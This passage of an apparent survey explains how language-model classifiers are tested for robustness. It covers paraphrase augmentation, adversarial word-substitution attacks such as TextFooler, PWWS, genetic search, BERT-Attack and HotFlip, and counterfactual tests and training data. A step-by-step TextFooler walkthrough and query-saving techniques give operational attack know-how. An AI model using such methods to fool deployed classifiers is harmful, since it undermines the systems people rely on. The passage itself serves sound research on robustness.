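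The first part is the ordinary penalty on a labelled text *x*₁, which is small when the model gives the correct answer *y*\* a high probability. In the second part, *x*₂ is an unlabelled text and *x̂*₂ is its paraphrase. The model's prediction for the original, *p̃*, is the target, and training changes only the prediction for the paraphrase to match it. CE is the cross-entropy, −Σ *p̃* log *p*, summed over the possible answers. The weight *λ* was 1 in most experiments. The program averages each part over a batch of texts.

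Suppose the model gives an unlabelled review a 90% probability of being positive, but its paraphrase only 60%. The cross-entropy is −0.9 ln 0.6 − 0.1 ln 0.4 = 0.551. It falls to its minimum, 0.325, when the paraphrase also gets 90%. *Unsupervised Data Augmentation with Naive Augmentation and without Unlabeled Data* (2020) writes this term as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which subtracts that minimum, so it falls from 0.226 to zero. When the target is fixed, both versions change the model in the same way.

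UDA spreads information from labelled to unlabelled texts. If a labelled review resembles a paraphrase of an unlabelled one, its label can influence the prediction for the unlabelled original, which can in turn influence the predictions for that text's other paraphrases. With 20 labelled film reviews and a large unlabelled set, UDA cut the error of a BERT model already adapted to film reviews from 6.5% to 4.2%.

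With so few labels, a model can memorise the labelled examples long before it has learned from the unlabelled texts. Xie and colleagues therefore temporarily leave out labelled examples on which the model's confidence exceeds a threshold, and raise that threshold as training proceeds. They also describe leaving out unlabelled examples on which the model is unsure, because its predictions for them are poor training targets.

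UDA's consistency term doesn't use labels, but it assumes that a paraphrase has the same correct label as the original. If back-translation drops the "no" from "no more suspense", the term trains the model to ignore that word. Xie and colleagues also note that back-translation gives little control over which words are kept. For topic classification, where a few keywords may determine the label, they replaced uninformative words instead.

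### Paraphrases with a chosen structure

Back-translation changes words more readily than grammar. In *Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks*, Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues (2018) found that 28.7% of back-translated sentences kept the top-level structure of the original. They trained a model, SCPN, that takes a sentence and a description of the structure its paraphrase should have.

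The description comes from a parse, a tree that divides a sentence into its grammatical parts. A template is the top two levels of the tree. For "She drove home", the template is a sentence made of a noun phrase and a verb phrase.

The researchers trained SCPN on over 50 million pairs of English sentences, each consisting of a sentence from a Czech–English corpus and a machine translation of its Czech counterpart. They parsed both sentences automatically, and SCPN learned to produce one sentence given the other and the desired parse. A separate model expands a short template into a full parse, so a user need only supply the template.

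Given a template of a prepositional phrase, a comma, a noun phrase and a verb phrase, SCPN turned "there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" into "in watching the child suffer, there is no pleasure". A sentiment classifier labeled the original correctly but misclassified the paraphrase.

Some sentences don't fit the template SCPN is given. For example, it turned a statement about "an excellent burglar" into the question "can i get a good burglar when the time comes?" The researchers filtered out paraphrases with too little word overlap or similarity to the original, then had crowd workers rate 100 of the remaining pairs. The workers judged 62% to be grammatical paraphrases, 19% ungrammatical paraphrases and 18% not paraphrases. Back-translation did about as well, at 65%, 17% and 18%.

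For each sentence, the researchers tried ten paraphrases from each method and counted the sentence as broken if any of them turned a correct prediction into a wrong one. On film-review sentences, SCPN broke 41.8% and back-translation 20.2%. Crowd workers then labelled samples of the paraphrases that had caused these errors. Their labels matched the originals for 77% of SCPN's paraphrases and 68% of the back-translated ones. Invalid paraphrases therefore inflate both percentages of broken sentences, but SCPN's lead is too large for them to explain. One SCPN paraphrase dropped the words "moody, heartbreaking", which carried part of the review's praise.

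Iyyer and colleagues also tried a version of beam search designed to give more varied back-translations. Crowd workers rated 49% of its outputs as not paraphrases.

### Rules that flip predictions

A single paraphrase that fools a model may reveal an isolated error or a general weakness. *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) introduces a method to find general weaknesses and express them as search-and-replace rules, called SEARs.

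They began by generating paraphrases through French and Portuguese and keeping those that made a correct prediction wrong. To judge whether a paraphrase *x′* kept the meaning of a sentence *x*, they used the score

*S*(*x*, *x′*) = min(1, *P*(*x′* | *x*) / *P*(*x* | *x*))

where *P*(*x′* | *x*) is the probability that the round trip turns *x* into *x′*. A sentence with many good paraphrases has to share the probability among them, so raw probabilities aren't comparable between sentences. Dividing by the probability that the sentence comes back unchanged makes them easier to compare. The researchers used crowd workers' judgements to set the minimum score at 0.0008, which accepts a paraphrase up to 1,250 times less probable than the unchanged sentence.

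The program next looked for the smallest change that separated each paraphrase from its original. Comparing "What color is it?" with "Which color is it?" yields the rule "What → Which" and narrower versions such as "What + noun → Which + noun". The program dropped rules that preserved meaning in less than 90% of cases, again judged by the score. This removed "What → Which" because it would produce questions like "Which is he doing?" The program then built the final list by repeatedly adding the remaining rule that exposed the most new errors, so the list contained little repetition.

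| Task | Rule | Example after the change | Correct answers that became wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment analysis | movie → film | Yeah, the film pretty much sucked. | 2% |
| Sentiment analysis | is → was | Ray Charles was legendary. | 4% |
| Questions about images | color → colour | What colour is the tray? | 2.2% |
| Questions about images | What + noun → Which + noun | Which color is the jet? | 3.9% |
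| Questions about a paragraph | ? → ?? | How long is the Rhine?? | 3% |

These models date from 2018, but the rules also show why a model fails. The training data for the image questions contained no questions beginning with "Which", so the rule that produces such questions exposed this gap.

The automatic score was less reliable for some tasks than others. Ribeiro and colleagues showed experts 20 rules per task, and on average the experts accepted 17.3 as meaning-preserving for sentiment analysis but only 8.7 for image questions. People's successful rewordings of reviews differed from the originals by an average of 43 character edits, compared with 9 for the program's, so a test built from the program's paraphrases covers mainly small variations.

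### Language models that reword and language models that invent

Paraphrase models such as SCPN can learn directly from pairs of sentences with the same meaning, and they need no pivot language when generating paraphrases. When Iyyer and colleagues trained SCPN without its structural input, 38.6% of its paraphrases kept the original sentence's template, a higher share than with back-translation. *SMCLM* (2025) still finds that most of the methods it compares stay fairly close to the source sentence, as measured by word overlap.

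Researchers now often give the task to an LLM. Chen, Tam and colleagues distinguish paraphrasing, which rewrites an existing example, from conditional generation, which writes a new example for a given label. An LLM can do either, depending on the prompt. The prompts and outputs below are invented examples.

| | Rewording | New example |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Rewrite this review without changing its meaning: "I watch a smart, sweet and playful romantic comedy." | Write a one-sentence film review that is positive. |
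| Output | The romantic comedy I'm watching is clever, charming and lighthearted. | The two leads are so funny together that I stayed for the credits. |

Researchers can compare a reworded review with its original to check whether the meaning stayed the same and whether a model's answer changed. A new review can serve as training data, but without an original it can't show whether a model is sensitive to wording, and someone has to check its label directly.

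That check can be difficult. Pluščec and Šnajder reproduce an example from GPT3Mix, a method in which an LLM is given a few labelled texts and writes another. Given two negative reviews, it wrote: "Excessively talky, occasionally absurd and much too long, Munich is a fascinating mess." GPT3Mix labelled this 79% negative, which is reasonable for a mixed review. Chen, Tam and colleagues describe another method, which keeps a generated text only if a classifier trained on the original data is confident about it. This removes many wrong labels, but probably also removes the difficult examples that a classifier could learn most from.

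*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4o mini to write five paraphrases of each of almost 53,000 multiple-choice questions. The prompt begins, "Paraphrase the following text 5 times, preserving the original meaning and avoiding negations." It also requires questions to remain questions and each version to be different. Banning negations removes one source of error but also excludes a form of wording that real users might choose.

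The quality of LLM paraphrases depends on the text as well as the model. *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (2026) compares paraphrases by several models, including DeepSeek v3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. No model was best on every dataset, and the differences between models were often no larger than those between datasets. Paraphrases of technical texts generally preserved meaning better than those of informal texts, and instructing the models to preserve the structure and key facts helped throughout.

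LLMs often have to be told explicitly to vary their wording. *Useful Diversity or Hallucinated Variety?* (2026) measures repeated wording in shopping queries that LLMs wrote from scratch. Instructions about sentence structure raised diversity most, while other added conditions left the share of distinct word pairs almost unchanged. The output of Gemini 3.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 became much more varied, but Qwen3's became more repetitive. A paper that reports only "LLM paraphrases" therefore omits the model and the prompt, which both affect the result.

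### Why an LLM's wording may be easier

LLMs tend to tidy a text when they reword it, and translation models can do the same. In a back-translation example that Pluščec and Šnajder reproduce, monks drink tea to stay awake during "mediation" in the original and "meditation" in the returned version. An LLM might turn "whats the bit of a cell that makes energy called" into "Which part of a cell produces energy?", which keeps the meaning but removes the misspelling and awkward grammar that a robustness test might need.

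The tidied text is also more predictable. *Can You Detect the Difference?* (2025) reports that rephrasings by LLaMA, a family of LLMs, had an average perplexity of 18, far below that of the human originals, and varied less in sentence length. LLaDA, which generates text by gradually filling in masked words instead of writing from left to right, produced less predictable rephrasings with a wider vocabulary.

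Romanou and colleagues found that GPT-4o's paraphrases of test questions did little harm to most models' scores and occasionally improved those of open-weight models. They suggest that the models may cope well with paraphrases, or that the paraphrases may be easier than the original questions, either because GPT-4o standardises the language or because models handle model-written text better. If the paraphrases are easier, a test built on them understates how brittle a model is.

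The evidence is mixed, since GPT-5 lost accuracy on the same paraphrases and Lunardi and colleagues measured significant declines across 34 models. But a decline doesn't prove that the new wording is harder. Lunardi and colleagues used public benchmarks released between 2017 and 2020, so the models may have seen the original questions during training. Paraphrasing would then lower scores by removing familiar wording and raise them by making the text clearer, and the measured change would combine both effects. Paraphrases written by people would help separate the two, because they remove the familiar wording without adding an LLM's style.

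## Adversarial rewriting by search

Adversarial attacks use the target model's outputs to choose their edits, so they can find failures that randomly chosen typos or synonym swaps would rarely trigger.

Attacks differ in how much access they have to the model. A black-box attack sends texts to the model, each counted as one query, and receives only the outputs, usually a probability for each label. A hard-label attack is a black-box attack that receives only the chosen label, without probabilities. A white-box attack can read the model's internal numbers and calculate gradients, which describe how a small change in the input would change the loss.

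### The four parts of an attack

Morris and colleagues built TextAttack on the idea that every attack combines four parts:

- The goal function decides whether an altered text counts as a success. An untargeted goal accepts any wrong label, while a targeted goal requires a particular one.
- The transformation produces candidate texts, for example by replacing a word with a synonym.
- The constraints reject candidates that stray too far from the original, for example because a noun has replaced a verb.
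- The search method decides which candidates to send to the target model and which to edit further.

Researchers can replace one part of an attack and keep the rest. To turn an attack on classifiers into one on translation systems, they need only a new goal function, such as changing every word of the output. The table shows how TextAttack implements seven well-known attacks. All seven have an untargeted goal and do not change stop words.

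| Attack | Substitutes | Other constraints | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Counter-fitted embeddings | Word similarity, part of speech, sentence similarity | Word ranking |
| PWWS | WordNet | None | Word ranking |
| BAE | BERT predictions | Sentence similarity | Word ranking |
| BERT-Attack | BERT predictions | Sentence similarity, number of changed words | Word ranking |
| Genetic attack | Counter-fitted embeddings | Word similarity, fluency, share of changed words | Genetic algorithm |
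| Particle swarm | HowNet | None | Particle swarm |
| HotFlip (words) | Words chosen by gradient | Word similarity, part of speech, number of changed words | Beam search |

### Why an attack has to search

If a text has *W* words and each has *T* possible substitutes, every word has *T* + 1 options, including staying as it is. Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) point out in *Searching for a Search Method* that this gives (*T* + 1)^*W* − 1 altered texts. Ten words with five substitutes each give 6¹⁰ − 1, or 60,466,175. A program making a thousand queries a second would need about 17 hours to try them all, and more than 100,000 years for a 20-word sentence.

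The search space is the set of altered texts that satisfy the constraints. A larger space gives the attack more chances to succeed. When Zang and colleagues ran the same search against BERT on SST-2, it succeeded on 74.4% of reviews using substitutes from embeddings, 80.9% using WordNet and 91.2% using HowNet, which offers the most substitutes.

An attack tests only a small part of this space, so its failure doesn't prove that no harmful edit exists. Certification methods try to supply that proof. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) defines the set of all texts that a fixed list of synonyms can produce from an input, and aims to guarantee that the model gives them all the same correct label. The guarantee doesn't cover substitutions that use words outside the list.

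### TextFooler, step by step

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, which is still a standard baseline according to *destroR* (2025), a benchmark for Bangla. The walk-through below applies TextFooler to the film review from the first section, using invented probabilities and lists of substitutes.

The program first sends the original review to the target model, which gives "positive" a probability of 96%. It then deletes each word in turn and queries the model again:

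| Deleted word | Probability of "positive" | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|
| playful | 73% | 23 |
| sweet | 81% | 15 |
| smart | 88% | 8 |
| comedy | 93% | 3 |
| romantic | 94% | 2 |
| watch | 95% | 1 |

The size of the fall is the word's importance score. If a deletion flips the label by itself, the program adds the rise in the new label's probability to the score. It also deletes and scores "I", "a" and "and", but then drops them from the ranking because they are stop words. It continues as follows:

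1. Take the most important word, "playful", and find up to 50 of its nearest neighbours in the counter-fitted embeddings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Suppose these are "mischievous", "lighthearted", "childish" and "play".
2. Discard "play", which is not an adjective.
3. Put each remaining candidate into the sentence and compare the result with the original using the Universal Sentence Encoder, a model that turns sentences into vectors. Suppose "childish" falls below the minimum similarity.
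4. Query the model with the other two. "Lighthearted" gives 88% and "mischievous" 74%. Neither flips the label, so keep "mischievous", which lowers the probability more.
5. Move on to "sweet" in the altered sentence. Suppose "gentle" gives 70%, "cute" 46% and "sugary" 39%.
6. Two of these flip the label to "negative". Choose the one that leaves the sentence most similar to the original, here "cute", and stop.

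The result is "I watch a smart, cute and mischievous romantic comedy", which people would still read as praise. The attack took 15 queries: one for the original, nine for the deletions and five for the substitutes. Real lists of substitutes are longer. TextFooler made an average of 166 queries to BERT on film-review sentences with a mean length of 20 words.

Meng and Wattenhofer (2020), in *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, report a model's probabilities at each step of a similar attack. A recurrent network gave a review of a dinosaur film an 84% probability of being negative. Changing "boredom" to "ennui" lowered this to 77%, then changing "save" to "preserve" lowered it to 63%, and changing "unfortunately" to "regrettably" lowered it to 43%, which flipped the label. Their attack also replaces the most important words first, but it uses the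 model's internals to choose the synonym that moves the text furthest towards the boundary between the two labels.

Jin and colleagues tested the ranking step by replacing it with random word choice while changing the same share of each text. BERT's accuracy on the film-review sentences was then 68.3%, compared with 11.5% under the full attack. The ranking matters less when the attack is allowed to try every word. In one such test on film reviews, Yoo and colleagues found that the attack succeeded 17.6% of the time with random order and 17.0% with ranking by deletion. In another, which used HowNet substitutes on longer Yelp reviews, ranking raised the success rate from 72.3% to 91.9%.

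### Greedy search, beam search and PWWS

TextFooler ranks the words by importance once and keeps that order, even though replacing one word can change how much the others matter. A full greedy search instead tries every substitute for every word, keeps the best single change, and repeats the process on the edited text.

Greedy search can miss two edits that work well only together, because it discards the first edit if another scores higher at that step. Beam search reduces this risk by keeping the *b* best texts at each step and extending each of them. With *b* = 1, it is the same as greedy search.

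Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, kept the single ranking but changed what it measures. In their attack, PWWS, a word's saliency *S* is the fall in the correct label's probability when an "unknown" token replaces the word. The program also finds the word's best synonym in WordNet and records the fall that this synonym causes, Δ*P*. It then ranks the words by

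*H*ᵢ = softmax(*S*)ᵢ × Δ*P*ᵢ

where softmax(*S*)ᵢ is *e* to the power of word *i*'s saliency, divided by the sum of the same quantity over all words. An important word without an effective synonym therefore moves down the list. The program replaces words in this order until the label flips.

In practice, the synonym's effect matters much more than the saliency. If "playful" and "watch" had saliencies of 0.23 and 0.01, their softmax weights would differ by only about 25%, but one word's best synonym can easily have ten times the effect of another's.

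The new ranking mainly reduced the number of edits. On IMDB reviews, PWWS lowered a convolutional network's accuracy to 5.5% by replacing 3.8% of the words. Ranking by saliency alone, also with WordNet, lowered it to 9.6% by replacing 14.4%. But PWWS must test every synonym of every word before it makes its first replacement.

PWWS also replaces a name with another of the same type, such as one place with another, choosing a name that is common in texts with other labels. This can change the facts of a news report even when its topic stays the same.

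### Evolving a population of texts

The genetic attack of Alzantot and colleagues works on 60 altered texts at once. For each edit, it picks a word at random, favouring those with many close neighbours in the counter-fitted embeddings. It takes the word's eight nearest neighbours, keeps the four that a language model scores as most natural in that position, and chooses the one that most raises the probability of the wrong label.

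The program creates the first generation by making one such edit to each of 60 copies of the original. Each later generation takes four steps:

1. Score every text by the probability that the target model gives to the wrong label, and stop if the best text flips the prediction.
2. Carry the best text over unchanged.
3. Draw pairs of parents, favouring those with high scores, and build a child from each pair by taking every word from one parent or the other at random.
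4. Make one further edit to each child.

If "clever" replaces "smart" in one parent and "cute" replaces "sweet" in the other, their child may inherit both changes. The program stops after at most 20 generations. It can change at most 20% of the words in a review or 25% of those in an entailment hypothesis. Hypotheses average nine words, so the limit usually allows only two replacements. The attack still succeeded on 70% of the entailment examples.

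Zang and colleagues replaced breeding with particle swarm optimisation. Each of the 60 "particles" is an altered text, and the program records the best version of each particle so far and the best version in the whole swarm. In each round, the program may copy words into a particle from its own best version and then from the swarm's. Over the rounds, the chance of copying from the particle's own best falls from 0.8 to 0.2, while the chance of copying from the swarm's best rises from 0.2 to 0.8. The search therefore explores widely at first and later concentrates on the most promising text.

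After each round, the program also makes a random replacement with probability max(0, 1 − 2*m*), where *m* is the share of words already changed. These random replacements become rarer as more words change, and stop once half the words are different.

### Substitutes from a masked language model

BAE and BERT-Attack rank words much as TextFooler does but, like CBERT, get their substitutes from BERT. *BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) hides the chosen word, takes BERT's 50 most likely predictions and removes those that change the part of speech or make the sentence too dissimilar to the original. It can also insert a new word beside an existing one. For "This film offers many delights and surprises", insertion alone produced "This lovely film platform offers many pleasant delights and surprises", which a BERT classifier labelled negative. TextFooler's version was "This flick citations disparate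 revel and surprises".

Inserting words made BAE considerably stronger. On Yelp reviews, it lowered BERT's accuracy from 95% to 31% when it could only replace words, to 25% when it could only insert them, and to 12% when it could do both at the same position. TextFooler lowered accuracy to 27%, so BERT's substitutes alone did not make BAE the stronger attack. Garg and Ramakrishnan suggest that BERT's predictions may disturb a BERT classifier less because both models started from the same parameters.

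*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) gives BERT the complete sentence, including the word to be replaced, which keeps the predictions closer to that word. If the word were masked, as in "I like the ___", "dog" would fit as well as "cat". The method also needs only one pass through BERT to produce candidates for every position. When BERT splits a rare word into several fragments, the program combines predictions for the fragments and keeps the most fluent combinations.

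Antonyms such as "hate" for "love" remain a risk, so Li and colleagues use a dictionary to remove them in sentiment tasks.

### Following the gradient

A white-box attack can estimate the effect of an edit without trying it. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, attacked a classifier that reads individual characters, and produced the "mooP" example from the first section. The classifier represents each character as a list of zeros with a single one, whose position identifies the character. Changing character *a* to *b* moves the one to another position, and HotFlip estimates the resulting change in the loss *J* as

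∂*J*/∂*x*⁽ᵇ⁾ − ∂*J*/∂*x*⁽ᵃ⁾

HotFlip obtains these derivatives for all positions and characters with one forward and one backward pass through the model. Trying every single-character change to a 200-character text with a 70-character alphabet would instead take 200 × 69 = 13,800 runs of the model. The estimate assumes that the loss changes linearly, so it can be wrong for a change as large as replacing a whole character. HotFlip therefore recalculates the gradient after each edit and uses beam search to find edits that work well together.

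HotFlip's character-level attack succeeded on 98% of AG's News texts. HotFlip did far worse when replacing whole words, which Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed only if the new word had a similar meaning and the same part of speech. With one or two replacements, it caused a sentiment classifier to mislabel only 41 reviews, or 2% of those the classifier had originally labeled correctly. In one otherwise negative review, changing "good" to "terrific" switched the label to positive.

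### How the number of queries grows

A word-ranking attack tests each word once and then tries its substitutes, so the number of model queries grows in proportion to the length of the text. Greedy search tries *W* × *T* edits in each round and may need up to *W* rounds, so its maximum number of queries grows with the square of the length. The genetic algorithm's maximum depends on the number of generations *g* and the population size *p*, but not on the length. The swarm's maximum increases with length because the program considers substitutes for every word before each random replacement.

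The next table applies Yoo and colleagues' formulas with five substitutes per word, a beam width of 8, 20 generations and a population of 60. The last two columns show the average number of queries they measured in successful attacks on BERT with substitutes from counter-fitted embeddings.

| Search | Growth | 10 words | 200 words | Measured, film-review sentences | Measured, Yelp reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
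| Word ranking by deletion | *WT* | 50 | 1,000 | 29 | 189 |
| Greedy | *W*²*T* | 500 | 200,000 | 35 | 810 |
| Beam | *bW*²*T* | 4,000 | 1,600,000 | 175 | 5,546 |
| Genetic | *gpT* | 6,000 | 6,000 | 516 | 5,098 |
| Particle swarm | *gpWT* | 60,000 | 1,200,000 | 2,413 | 20,279 |

The formulas describe roughly the worst case, since successful attacks usually stop much earlier and strict constraints leave many words with fewer than five substitutes. The extra computation that greedy search requires is negligible for single sentences but substantial for full reviews.

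Li and colleagues compared the queries that three complete attacks made to BERT classifiers:

| Dataset | Average words | BERT-Attack | TextFooler | Genetic attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI hypotheses | 8 | 16 | 60 | 613 |
| AG's News | 43 | 213 | 357 | 3,495 |
| Yelp | 157 | 273 | 743 | 6,137 |
| IMDB | 215 | 454 | 1,134 | 6,493 |
| Fake news | 885 | 1,558 | 4,403 | 28,508 |

TextFooler needed five to eight queries per word throughout. The genetic attack's figures for IMDB and fake news come from only 50 texts each.

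Sending many queries to the target model takes time and may alert whoever runs it. *BufferSearch* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2023) records how well each substitution worked in earlier attacks and uses a statistical test to skip unpromising ones. This reduced the number of queries by about a third on average.

Other methods shorten the ranking step. One removes each half of the text in turn, keeps the half whose removal hurts the prediction more, and divides it again. It can find an influential word among 215 with about 16 queries instead of 215, but it may overlook important words in the half it discards. *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* (Belde, Ramkumar and Rusert, 2025) describes a method that finds the most influential sentence and then tests the words within it. On IMDB reviews, this took 362 queries against DistilBERT, a smaller version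 of BERT, compared with 425 for word-by-word ranking and 484 for repeated halving. It saved no queries against a classifier built on Llama 3, an LLM from 2024.

### From BERT to LLM-based classifiers

Most of the attacks above have published results on IMDB reviews. Where a paper gives only accuracies, the table lists attack success rates calculated from them with the formula from the first section.

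| Attack | Year | Target model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic | 2018 | Recurrent network | 97% |
| PWWS | 2019 | Recurrent network | 98% |
| TextFooler | 2019 | BERT | 85% |
| Particle swarm | 2019 | BERT | 99% |
| BERT-Attack | 2020 | BERT | 87% |
| BAE, replacing and inserting | 2020 | BERT | 81% |
| Word ranking with WordNet | 2025 | Llama 3 | 98% |

These rates aren't comparable across attacks, because the papers used different constraints, models and text lengths. The first six are also dated, since they come from tests on models that are now far behind the best. The last row, from Belde and colleagues, shows that a simple attack of the same type still worked on a much larger model. The Llama 3 classifier had a clean accuracy of 92%, and the attack flipped nearly all its correct answers by changing an average of 7% of the words, with about 430 queries per successful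 attack.

Model size did not explain robustness in these tests. The same attack succeeded on 99% of reviews against DistilBERT but only 70% against DeBERTa, another BERT-style model and much smaller than Llama 3. However, the attack took synonyms from WordNet without checking that they fitted the context, and it could change any number of words. Some of its successes may therefore have changed the meaning, so the 98% probably overstates how often valid rewording causes the model to make an error. The result for Llama 3 also does not establish how the best current models would perform.

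All the black-box attacks in the table need probabilities, which an LLM service may not provide. A label alone doesn't show whether an unsuccessful edit brought the model closer to an error. *PivotAttack* (2026) therefore looks for "pivot" words, which keep the prediction stable as long as they stay in place. If the model still labels a review "positive" after almost any change to the other words, the unchanged words are the pivots. The program finds them with a multi-armed bandit, a method of dividing a limited number of trials among competing options. It then replaces the pivots with synonyms.

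*LBA* (2026) also works from labels alone. It searches within a fixed number of queries for the altered text that flips the label with the best combination of fluency and similarity to the original.

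## Edits that change the correct answer

Tests built from label-preserving edits can show that a model is too sensitive to wording, but not that it is too insensitive. A classifier that gave every text the same answer would have a flip rate of zero. Similarly, a classifier that looks only for the word "poor" correctly labels "The food is poor" as negative, and still does if a tester misspells "food" or replaces it with "meal". If the tester instead changes the sentence to "The food is not poor", the classifier still answers "negative", which is now wrong.

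Researchers call an edited text a counterfactual when the edit changes the correct answer. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Truth or Twist?* that in work on explaining models, the same word means an edit that changes the model's prediction.

### CheckList: a rule in place of a label

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, adapted a method from software testing. Their toolkit, CheckList, has three types of test:

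- A minimum functionality test is a set of simple sentences with known answers, usually built from a template.
- An invariance test makes a label-preserving edit and expects the same prediction.
- A directional expectation test makes an edit that should move the prediction in a known direction or to a particular answer.

A person writes the template or editing rule, and a program applies it to many texts. For the last two types, the rule also supplies the expected result, so nobody has to label the texts. The score is the failure rate, the share of cases that break the rule. An invariance case counts as a failure only if the prediction changes and its probability moves by more than 0.1, so that trivial changes are ignored.

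One of the tasks was to decide whether two questions ask the same thing. Replacing a person's name in both questions should not affect the answer, and BERT failed this invariance test in 11.8% of cases. Replacing the name in only one question makes the two no longer duplicates, and BERT failed this directional test in 35.1% of cases. RoBERTa's failure rates were 9.4% and 30.1%, so both models often missed a name change that altered the correct answer.

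Some directional tests are too lenient to catch a model that ignores the edit. One adds "You are lame." to a tweet about an airline, and the model fails if its sentiment score rises by more than 0.1. Google's commercial model failed 34.6% of these cases in 2019, but a model that ignored the added sentence would pass because its score would not rise. To catch such a model, the test has to require a different answer.

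The simple sentences also revealed faults that ordinary test sets had missed. BERT correctly classified 91.5% of the SST-2 validation sentences that contain a negation, but it failed 84.8% of cases such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", where the correct label is positive or neutral. Commercial models from Microsoft, Google and Amazon failed at least 90% of these cases. All of these systems are now several generations old.

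### Contrast sets written by experts

Rules work for names and added phrases, but many edits that change the answer require an understanding of the whole text. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, therefore had experts, most of whom had built the original datasets, edit test examples by hand. The experts made small changes that usually altered the correct answer and assigned the new answers themselves. They did not use a model's predictions, so that the edits would not target one model's weaknesses.

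A contrast set is a group of edited versions of one test example. The main score, contrast consistency, is the share of sets for which the model gets the original and every edited version right. If each set has one edit, a model that ignores the edited words gets half the texts right but has a consistency of zero.

The researchers made contrast sets for ten datasets, five of which appear below. Scores are percentages on each dataset's usual measure.

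| Dataset | Task | Original texts | Edited texts | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Sentiment of film reviews | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| Perspectrum | Whether an argument supports a claim | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
| BoolQ | Yes/no questions about a passage | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| DROP | Counting and arithmetic on a passage | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| UD English | Which word a phrase belongs to | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |

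In the last task, the phrase "with local US commanders" in "They demanded talks with local US commanders" belongs to "talks". If the ending becomes "with great urgency", the phrase belongs to "demanded". The program's consistency was below the 25% expected from guessing between the two words. It apparently chose the same word by default and rarely used the rest of the phrase.

The edited texts might be harder than the originals, so Gardner and colleagues tested themselves on four datasets, with nobody answering items they had written. Their score fell by only 0.4 points on IMDB and 1.2 on Perspectrum. On Quoref, a reading-comprehension dataset, their score fell by 6.8 points and the model's fell by 15.1, so greater difficulty may explain part of the model's drop.

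Most edits took one to three minutes each, or 17 to 50 hours per thousand. A low score on a contrast set shows that the model has a fault, but a model with a high score may still have one, because the experts can write only a few of the possible edits.

### Counterfactually augmented data

The same kind of edit can supply training data. Classifiers often learn spurious patterns, associations that hold in a dataset but do not determine the answer. For example, a word-counting classifier trained on film reviews treated "romantic" as a sign of praise and "horror" as a sign of criticism.

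Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, asked crowd workers to edit reviews to fit the opposite label without making unnecessary changes. One worker changed "worst" to "wildest" and a rating of 3 stars to 8, but kept "sports movie". Words the workers kept appear in both the positive and negative versions of a review, so they no longer predict the label.

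The researchers used the requested label as the new correct answer. They read every edited review and rejected about 2%. For textual entailment, three other workers checked each pair, and the researchers discarded about 9% of the data. Collecting all the data cost $10,778.

To measure the benefit, they trained BERT on 1,700 original reviews plus an edited version of each, and compared it with BERT trained on 3,400 originals. Accuracies are in percent:

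| Test set | 3,400 originals | 1,700 originals and 1,700 edits |
|---|---|---|
| Original IMDB reviews | 90.2 | 88.5 |
| Edited IMDB reviews | 86.1 | 95.1 |
| Amazon reviews | 80.0 | 85.1 |
| Twitter posts | 79.3 | 82.9 |
| Yelp reviews | 85.3 | 89.4 |

The gain on edited reviews is the weakest evidence. Another BERT model could tell edited reviews from originals 77% of the time, so the classifier may partly have learned the workers' editing habits. The gains on Amazon, Twitter and Yelp are more convincing because nobody had edited those texts. The two training sets were the same size, so the amount of data does not explain the gains.

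For entailment, the researchers tested BERT only on SNLI and its edited versions. With 8,300 training pairs in each condition, training with the edits raised accuracy on edited pairs from 55.4% to 67.1% but lowered it on original pairs from 77.8% to 73.5%.

### Equal numbers of examples

In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) tested whether the entailment edits help on text from other sources. They trained RoBERTa on three sets: the 1,700 original SNLI pairs that the workers had edited, those originals with their edits (8,300 pairs in all), and 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs. The third set is a real-data baseline, which replaces the edits with more genuine examples. It is harder to beat than duplicated originals because it contains new information. They trained 20 times on each set with varied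 settings, and repeated the baseline with five different samples.

The main test was MNLI, an entailment dataset drawn from ten sources of text, whereas SNLI's premises describe everyday scenes. Training on the 1,700 originals plus the edits gave higher median accuracy than training on the originals alone, but no higher than training on 8,300 ordinary pairs. The model trained with edits did worse than both of the others on a diagnostic test that adds "and false is not true" to every hypothesis, which leaves the correct answer unchanged.

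This may be partly because edited text is repetitive. The set with edits contained 42,500 different four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the ordinary set of the same size.

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, propose a further explanation. Suppose a premise mentions two children eating pizza, and a worker changes "The two children are eating" to "The two children are drinking". A model trained on this pair learns that the verb matters, but it also learns to ignore "two", which appears in both versions with opposite answers. Yet changing "two" to "three" would also change the answer.

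They prove a version of this for a linear model with two kinds of input, those that determine the answer and those that are only associated with it. If the edits change all the inputs that determine the answer, training gives the merely associated inputs a weight of zero. If the edits change only some of the determining inputs, training also gives the unchanged ones a weight of zero, and the model can perform worse than one trained without the edits.

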